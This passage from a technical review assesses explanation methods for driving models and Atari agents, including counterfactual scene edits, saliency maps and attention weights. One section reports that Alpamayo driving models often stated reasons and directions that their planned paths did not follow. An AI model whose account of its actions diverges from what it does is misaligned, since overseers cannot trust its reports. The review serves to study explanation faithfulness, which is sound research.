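In one scene, the most influential object was a tennis racket. With about fifteen noisy measurements per scene, an unlikely object will occasionally rank first by chance. Filling in a patch of empty road and measuring the resulting shift would help show whether the racket's effect was larger than noise.

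Vision-language models also state reasons, so an experimenter can check whether the stated reasons and the driving change together. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) ran this check on AutoVLA, Alpamayo-1.5 and Alpamayo-R1. The two Alpamayo models share a design, but only Alpamayo-1.5 had a reinforcement-learning stage. In an open-loop test on camera images, the researchers removed the object that each model had named as its reason, along with its shadows and reflections, from every frame and camera view where it appeared.

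None of the models' new explanations still mentioned the removed object, but their plans didn't always match those explanations. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's original explanation was that it would move right because a stopped truck was blocking the left side of its lane. With the truck removed, the explanation was that it would move left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its planned path stayed about the same. Someone who read only the explanations would have concluded that removing the truck had changed the driving.

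The mismatch was common even without edits. When Alpamayo-1.5's stated direction was left or right, its path ended on that side in 71 of 155 scenes, which is no better than chance. Alpamayo-R1's path matched its stated direction in 59 of 121 scenes, so there is no sign that the reinforcement-learning stage helped. AutoVLA's path matched in 66 of 74 scenes.

Chembu and colleagues described changes to the scene in words, without editing the images. They tested ten driving models with different training and compared the planned paths with reference paths in open loop. Most models changed their plans either too much or hardly at all. The method tests whether a model can act on an imagined change, which is a different ability from responding to what is in the picture.

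### Altered construction sites in CARLA

Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025), in *PlanT 2.0*, avoided the problems of image editing by testing a policy that receives a list of objects and a simple road map. The policy, also called PlanT 2.0, learned by imitating a rule-based expert in CARLA. It drove well in closed loop, with a driving score of 92.4 on short routes, compared with 97.0 for the expert. The researchers tested the edits in open loop, changing the scene and reading the policy's planned path and speed.

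In the original scene, a construction site blocked the car's lane. When the site was moved to the opposite lane, the plan still swerved as if the car's own lane were blocked. It also changed course when the site was at the right-hand side of the lane. When the cones were removed but the warning sign in front of them was left in place, the plan went straight on towards the sign. The policy had apparently learned to make a fixed manoeuvre whenever it detected cones, wherever they were.

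Next, they turned the car on the spot while oncoming traffic made it unsafe to pull out. When the car pointed straight ahead, the policy planned to wait. Once they had turned it about 10 to 15 degrees, the policy planned to drive at normal speed in all four scenarios they tried. The expert pulled out only when the road was clear, so in the training data a car at an angle nearly always had a clear road. The angle was a consequence of the expert's decision to pull out, like the dashboard light that comes on when a human driver brakes.

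A third shortcut involved a parked vehicle that pulls out in front of the car. The planned speed correctly fell as the researchers placed the car closer to the vehicle, but at distances below six metres it jumped to 36 kilometres per hour, with the car heading straight at the vehicle. In training, the vehicle had always pulled out before the car got that close.

The construction-site results are illustrated examples without counts, so they show that the failure happens but not how often. Poor vision can't be the cause, because the policy received each object's exact position. Gerstenecker and colleagues expect camera-based policies trained on similar data to learn the same shortcuts, but they did not test any.

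Reinforcement learning might remove the shortcut based on the car's angle, but not the one based on cones if cones always blocked the agent's own lane in training. CaRL is a planner trained by reinforcement learning and also takes its input directly from CARLA, so it would be a good planner to test with the same edits.

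## Checking saliency maps against the edits

Some saliency maps use much the same method as the driving tests, which is to hide an object, run the network again, and measure how much the output changes. Researchers can therefore check such a map against larger or better controlled edits. These checks have often failed to support the explanations that people drew from maps, but in a few cases a map has matched the edits well.

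### Formulas for gradient, perturbation and object maps

Let *x* be the observation, *x*ᵢ one of its pixels, and *f*(*x*) the output that the map should explain, such as the logit of the chosen action. A gradient map gives pixel *i* the score

Sᵢ = |∂f(x) / ∂xᵢ|

A gradient map scores each pixel by the rate at which the network's output changes as the pixel gets slightly brighter or darker. One backward pass gives the scores for all the pixels, so gradient maps take little compute.

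A perturbation map tests one region at a time. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blur the picture around a point (*i*, *j*):

x′ = (1 − M) × x + M × blur(x)

The mask *M* is close to 1 at the chosen point and fades towards 0 a few pixels away. The score is

S(i, j) = ½ × ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖²

where *z*(*x*) lists the logits of all the actions. The formula squares the change in each logit, adds up the squares and halves the total. On pictures of 80 by 80 pixels, a blur at every fifth pixel means running the network about 256 times per frame.

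An object map covers a whole object *o* with the background colour, which gives a new picture *x*ₒ. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) scores the object by the change in the Q-value, which is a DQN agent's estimate of the return after action *a*:

wₒ = Q(x, a) − Q(xₒ, a)

A negative score marks a "bad" object, because the predicted return rises when the object disappears. *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) presents the same method. Both papers illustrate it on Ms. Pac-Man, and their claim that it is clearer than a gradient map is based on visual inspection.

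Blurring a region and covering an object are both scene edits that change the pixels but not the game, so a covered ghost can still catch the player. The saliency map records only the network's immediate response.

The gradient is also related to edits. For a small enough change to the picture,

f(x′) − f(x) ≈ Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ) × (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)

so a gradient, with its signs kept, predicts the effect of any tiny edit. It may be a poor guide to a large one.

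### Why a map and an edit can disagree

Suppose that in the road game the logit for waiting is 4 whenever the car is at least 20 grey levels darker than the road, and shrinks towards 0 as the contrast falls from 20 to 0. The car's brightness is 76 and the road's is 150, so the contrast is 74.

| Change to the picture | Contrast | Logit for waiting | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighten the car by one grey level | 73 | 4 | 0 |
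| Blur the car until its contrast halves | 37 | 4 | 0 |
| Cover the car with the road's colour | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Repaint the car blue | 121 | 4 | 0 |

The car is the agent's only reason for waiting, but a gradient map and a weak blur would both leave it unmarked. An object map would mark it. The agent also waits for a blue car, so it would be wrong to take that mark to mean "the agent stops for red". Each calculation is correct, but only changing the car's colour tests the claim about colour.

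The perturbation formula can also mark a region that has no effect on the agent's choice. If a blur raises all six of the agent's action logits by 1, the action probabilities don't change, but the formula gives the region a score of ½ × 6 = 3.

A change in a DQN agent's Q-values can reflect a change in the estimated value of the situation, in the comparison between actions, or both. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) found that most saliency-map methods regularly highlighted the displayed score, which is a good guide to the value of the situation. Maps from SARFA, a method designed to isolate the chosen action, did not highlight the score in any example they examined.

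The last difficulty is choosing what to put in place of the part of the image being removed. Greydanus and colleagues chose a blur because a grey square adds colour and edges, and might make an image classifier more confident that it sees an elephant. But a blurred ball is still outside the agent's training distribution. Covering an Atari sprite with plain background gives an image closer to one the game could produce, provided there was nothing behind the sprite.

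### The evidence behind 46 claims

Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers that cited the main saliency-map methods and found 46 claims about agents in 11 of them. All 46 described the highlighted region as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also included an explanation of its behaviour.

| Type of map | Claims | With an explanation | With further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 21 | 19 | 0 |
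| Perturbation | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Object | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Attention | 9 | 8 | 0 |

The two object-map claims came from a team that edited the game image to test whether agents had memorised their routes. In Ms. Pac-Man, the team put an extra pellet beside a path the agent had followed in training, and the agent did not eat it. In Space Invaders, the team turned the usual triangle of enemy ships upside down. The agent kept shooting from the left as before and failed to clear them.

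The third claim was that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface for oxygen. The paper that made this claim reports additional episodes, in which the agent usually died by suffocation. This supports the claim about behaviour but doesn't test whether the agent uses the oxygen meter.

The survey shows that researchers had rarely checked their explanations by 2019, but an unchecked explanation may still be right, so Atrey and colleagues tested three themselves. They used agents trained with A2C on Toybox's versions of Breakout and Amidar, and made gradient, perturbation and object saliency maps of the same edited scenes.

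### Case 1: Breakout's shifted tunnel

In Breakout, the saliency maps highlighted the area around a tunnel through the bricks, which fits the popular idea that agents aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues reasoned that if agents do this, the tunnel should stay about equally salient wherever it is. They shifted the whole wall sideways and measured the average saliency in a box around the tunnel. The saliency decreased when the wall moved left and increased when it moved right.

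The paddle was on the right in that scene, so they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left. The pattern still did not carry over to the new position. The tunnel's saliency depended on its position on the screen, but a viewer who saw only ordinary frames could easily have attributed it to the tunnel itself.

However, this experiment measured saliency but not whether the agent sent the ball towards the tunnel, which was part of the claim under test. An agent could aim equally well at every tunnel and still produce uneven saliency maps, because the later layers of its network have separate weights for each part of the screen. Tosch and colleagues timed how quickly a PPO agent hit a brick blocking each tunnel. Their test is better evidence against the idea that agents aim at tunnels, though it used a different agent.

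### Case 2: Amidar's score

In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player. The agent might have learned to connect a rising score with reward, or, since the game hardly varies, it might have used the score to track its place in the game and choose the next turn. Atrey and colleagues tested the second idea by changing the displayed number in four ways, with 50 runs of up to 1,000 steps for each.

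They then compared the edited and original games step by step, and calculated the correlation between the change in reward and the change in the score's saliency:

| Edit to the displayed score | Object map | Perturbation map | Gradient map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | not given |
| Random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
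| Starts at 3,000 and counts down | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

All four edits changed how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died early, but the score's saliency over time stayed close to what it was without the edits. The largest correlation between the changes in reward and saliency was 0.286, which accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variation.

The main text describes all but one of the object-map correlations as insignificant, but the appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. This discrepancy matters little, because the correlations are weak either way and the calculation appears to treat 1,000 successive steps as independent observations, which makes the p-values too small.

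Atrey and colleagues rightly conclude that the maps are not enough to determine the agent's behaviour, but their result partly supports the maps. The maps marked the score as important, and changing the score did affect play. If the agent was using a false number to choose its turns, an accurate map should have kept highlighting that number while the agent walked into enemies. The maps could not show how the agent used the score.

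A null edit elsewhere in the display would have helped show whether the agent depends on the score or plays badly after any unfamiliar change.

### Case 3: Amidar's enemies

Enemies near the player seemed more salient than distant ones, which suggested that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and avoid them. Atrey and colleagues first checked this impression over 1,000 frames of ordinary play. In the object maps, the correlation between an enemy's distance and its saliency ranged from −0.298 to 0.119 across the five enemies, with no consistent direction. When they then moved salient enemies closer to the player or farther away, the correlations were between −0.063 and 0.039, so distance had no detectable effect on saliency.

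In the perturbation maps, all five enemies were more salient during ordinary play when they were closer, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32. So the viewer's impression was correct for this kind of map, although Atrey and colleagues report no correlation. When they moved the enemies, the correlation disappeared for four of them and a weak one remained for the fifth (−0.126).

Distance may have coincided with something else that made enemies salient, such as their position in the maze. But enemies in Amidar follow fixed loops, so moving one creates a scene the agent has probably never seen. As in Breakout, the experiment measured saliency and not the agent's actions, so it can't show whether the agent avoids nearby enemies.

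The three cases come from two games and one training method, apparently with one agent per game. Atrey and colleagues call their choice of model arbitrary, since they aimed to demonstrate a way of testing explanations. Three examples are enough to show that a plausible reading of a map can fail, but they can't show how often this happens.

### Attention compared with object removal in PlanT 2.0

*Attention Is Not Relevance* (Lusvarghi and Gozalvez, 2026) reports a much larger comparison, covering more than 80,000 driving scenes. It used PlanT 2.0, the planner that swerved for construction sites in the opposite lane, to test whether the objects with the most attention were also the ones whose removal changed the plan.

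An attention weight measures how strongly the network mixes information about one object into one part of its output. PlanT 2.0 has eight layers with eight sets of weights each, which can be combined in several ways. The results below use the sum over all layers and sets, the same method used for the original PlanT.

For comparison, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez removed each object in turn and calculated its relevance:

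R = max(Δv / 2.0, ADE / 1.5)

Here Δv is the change in planned speed in metres per second, and ADE is the average distance in metres between the old and new paths. An object counts as relevant if R is greater than 1. If removing a car raises the planned speed from 5 to 8 metres per second and shifts the path by 0.3 metres, R is the larger of 1.5 and 0.2, so the car is relevant.

The divisors 2.0 and 1.5 come from a null edit, which reorders PlanT's list of objects without changing the scene. PlanT's plan still changes somewhat, so Lusvarghi and Gozalvez measured these changes and set each divisor so that 99 per cent of them fell below it.

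They ranked the objects by attention and kept those down to the first one whose score was more than 1.1 times the next (the threshold β). Recall is the share of relevant objects that were kept, and precision is the share of kept objects that were relevant.

| Road | Precision, one chosen | Precision, two chosen | Recall, one relevant object | Recall, two relevant objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single lane, straight | 27.9% | 25.8% | 98.3% | no such scenes |
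| Several lanes, straight | 25.1% | 18.5% | 90.5% | 48.6% |
| Single lane, intersection | 52.0% | 49.4% | 85.5% | 48.1% |
| Several lanes, intersection | 50.9% | 47.3% | 85.3% | 47.6% |

The recall figures use β = 1.1 and the precision figures use β = 2.0, the best setting for each, so a user could not get both results with one value of β.

On a simple road, PlanT's attention nearly always fell on the one relevant object, mostly because it tended to fall on whatever was directly ahead. PlanT may have learned this tendency from the expert it imitated, which sets its speed by the vehicle in front. But that vehicle often made no difference to the plan, so precision was low. In one intersection scene, attention fell on a vehicle ahead that was already leaving and not on another that was crossing the car's path.

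The recall of about 48 per cent with two relevant objects may be low partly because of the cut-off rule. The rule stops at the first 10 per cent drop in attention score, so it will often select only one object, and selecting exactly one of the two relevant objects every time would give a recall of 50 per cent. If the attention scores are 10, 8 and 3, β = 1.1 selects only the first object, while β = 2.0 selects the first two. Some of the missed objects may therefore have ranked second, and a different cut-off could have included them.

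The removal test is an imperfect reference too. It misses both cars in cases like the T-junction, so attention to them counts as a mistake. An object with a small but real effect also counts as irrelevant if the effect falls below the thresholds of 2 metres per second or 1.5 metres. Still, these problems would have to be very common to explain why about three quarters of the chosen objects on straight roads counted as irrelevant.

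PlanT 2.0 learned by imitation and receives lists of objects, so the percentages don't apply to saliency maps over pixels for agents trained by reinforcement learning. They do show that attention weights can be a poor substitute for removing objects, even when the model receives a perfect list of them.

### Agents with planted hints

The best-known evidence for saliency maps comes from an experiment in which the researchers planted the agents' main cue. Greydanus and colleagues added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of each frame in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. For one group of agents, the pixels showed which action a strong expert would take. A control group received random hints. Both groups were trained with supervised learning to imitate the expert, and both played at least as well as the human baseline. The researchers could not tell the groups apart by watching them play.

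The perturbation maps separated the two groups clearly in all three games. They also helped non-experts. Of 31 students who watched videos of two Breakout agents, 11 correctly said the control agent had the more robust strategy. After the same students watched the videos with maps added, 18 answered correctly.

This shows that a perturbation map can expose a shortcut that watching the agent does not reveal. But the test suited the method unusually well, because the cue had its own patch of the screen and finding the patch was enough to identify it. In the road game, the car's colour and outline share the same pixels, so locating those pixels would not show which of the two the agent relies on. The researchers called their example "contrived" in an early version of the paper, and Maier and colleagues note that it was the only case in which the researchers verified their maps.

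Comparing a map with a known answer is still a good way to test it, and Maier and colleagues have built a more demanding test bed for doing so. They rewrote the Atari console so that gradients can pass through it, while its memory and screen exactly match those of a reference emulator in 64 games. A researcher can use a map to trace a pixel back to part of the console's program or memory, then compare the result with the known mechanism. So far they have demonstrated this for the path from joystick to screen. The test bed tests map methods on the console, not on a trained agent.

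### Benchmarks of map quality

Huber and colleagues compared five perturbation methods on DQN agents in four Atari games, using 1,000 frames per game. In their first test, they replaced the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. If a saliency map reflects what the network has learned, it should change a great deal as the weights are replaced.

The saliency maps from Greydanus and colleagues' blur method changed surprisingly little when the output layer was randomized. Replacing the blur with black circles barely helped, but scoring only the chosen action made the maps more sensitive to the randomization. The weakness therefore came from the formula's sum over all actions.

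The second test started with a fully covered picture and uncovered 84 pixels (about 1.2 per cent of the picture) at a time, beginning with the most salient. If the map is good, the network's output for the original action should recover quickly. Huber and colleagues measured the area under this recovery curve and compared it with the area for random maps.

Which maps scored best depended on whether the picture was covered with black or random noise. One measure was the advantage of the chosen action, or how much better it is than the alternatives. On this measure in Ms. Pac-Man, SARFA scored 1.70 with black covers, compared with 0.06 for random maps. With noise covers, SARFA scored −0.74 and random maps −0.22. Random maps also beat every method in Frostbite and Space Invaders when the cover was noise. Using noise to make SARFA's maps as well raised its Ms. Pac-Man score with noise covers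 to 1.12, but SARFA lost most of its lead with black covers.

A saliency map made by covering parts of the image in black predicts the effect of covering those parts. This is somewhat useful, but it falls far short of predicting what happens when a car turns blue or moves to another lane. The recovery test also consists almost entirely of images that no game would draw, so a good score does not guarantee that the map agrees with the results of realistic edits.

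*Why the Agent Made that Decision* trains a second network, VisionMask, to produce the maps. In Super Mario Bros., keeping only the highlighted parts of the picture preserved the agent's action in 95.9 per cent of frames, compared with 16.9 per cent for the blur method. VisionMask has an advantage in this comparison because it is trained to preserve the action. Filling the hidden parts with black instead of the usual background also changed the results, lowering one quality score from 67.5 to 51.7 but improving another.

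The VisionMask paper also reports removing some highlighted objects. Erasing a piranha plant changed Mario's action from moving left to jumping right, and erasing a shark in Seaquest made the submarine stop firing. These tests cover only individual frames, but they are the right kind of follow-up. In the paper's survey, over 89 per cent of 63 participants found the maps helpful, which measures how convincing the maps are, not whether they are correct.

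A map can also help with debugging without explaining any behaviour. Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, found plain gradient maps too noisy to help. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network, exposed a fault in a Seaquest agent that was scoring a respectable 3,000 points or more. The part of the network that estimates value showed strong but chaotic gradients, which the researchers traced to two programming errors. They judged the maps by eye, but anyone could check the errors in the code.

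### Saliency totals that matched the edits

Beylier and colleagues offer the strongest support for using saliency maps with reinforcement-learning agents. They sum the saliency on each object over a fixed set of frames, which gives a total they can compare between agents and track during training.

In Breakout, agents trained with DQN and a related method, QR-DQN, ended up with about 60 per cent of their saliency on the bricks. For A2C and PPO agents, the figure was about 20 per cent. The researchers then recoloured the bricks and calculated the relative change in score:

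Δr = (score after the edit − score before) / score before

Δr came close to −1, an almost total failure, for DQN and QR-DQN, but stayed near 0 for A2C and PPO. The null edit to the score display and wall had no measurable effect on any of the four agents. The difference in brick saliency also appeared with three other map methods, including gradient and perturbation maps.

The saliency totals identified which agents were vulnerable to the edit, even though some of the others played just as well. But agents that hardly responded to the new colour still had a fifth of their saliency on the bricks, so the totals alone don't measure reliance. The four algorithms also form only two groups, which differ in much more than their brick saliency. A stronger test would be to check whether DQN agents with more saliency on the bricks lose more points than other DQN agents. The result shows why Atrey and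 colleagues' findings for A2C in Breakout may not hold for DQN.

In a second experiment, Beylier and colleagues trained A2C agents on versions of Pong with two balls. They tested 20 agents per version in 100 trials where an agent could reach only one of the balls. The agents mostly went for the ball with more saliency, and some still pursued a ball that had never earned them any reward. Swapping the balls' colours did not change the agents' preferences, so they were distinguishing the balls by something else, which the saliency totals do not show.

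### How to score a map against edits

The comparison in PlanT 2.0 suggests a procedure that would also work for agents that play from images.

1. **Fix the map first.** Choose the method, the fill and the output to explain before running any edits. For a claim about actions, use the chosen action's probability and not the value estimate.
2. **Choose frames without looking at their maps.** Take them from many episodes and several training seeds, and leave out frames where objects overlap.
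3. **Give each object a map score.** Add up the saliency inside its outline. Report the average per pixel as well, because a large object collects more saliency by size alone.
4. **Edit each object in the game state.** Remove it in one test and recolour it in another, let the game redraw the whole stack of pictures, and measure the total variation distance between the action probabilities.
5. **Set a noise floor with null edits.** Count an object as relevant only if its distance exceeds nearly all of theirs.
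6. **Remove suspicious pairs.** If two objects might each be enough to cause the action, remove them together as well as separately.
7. **Compare the map with simple rivals.** These should include random scores, a ranking by size, a ranking by closeness to the player, and a map of the same network with random weights. A map that can't beat "the nearest object matters most" adds little.

In this constructed example from the road game, the noise floor is 0.05:

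| Object | Share of saliency | Distance when removed | Distance when recoloured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Hut | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Lamp | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Score display | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Tree | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The car and the lamp count as relevant under the removal test. The saliency map ranks the car and the hut highest, so one of its top two objects matches. Only the lamp counts as relevant under the recolouring test, and the map ranks the car highest, so its top object doesn't match.

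A rank correlation over all five objects would hide this. The correlation is 0.5 for removal and 0.6 for recolouring, so the map appears to do better on recolouring, the test it failed. Four of the five recolouring distances are below the noise floor, so their order is meaningless, but matching it still raises the map's correlation. The experimenter should therefore report how many relevant objects the map identified, separately for each kind of edit.
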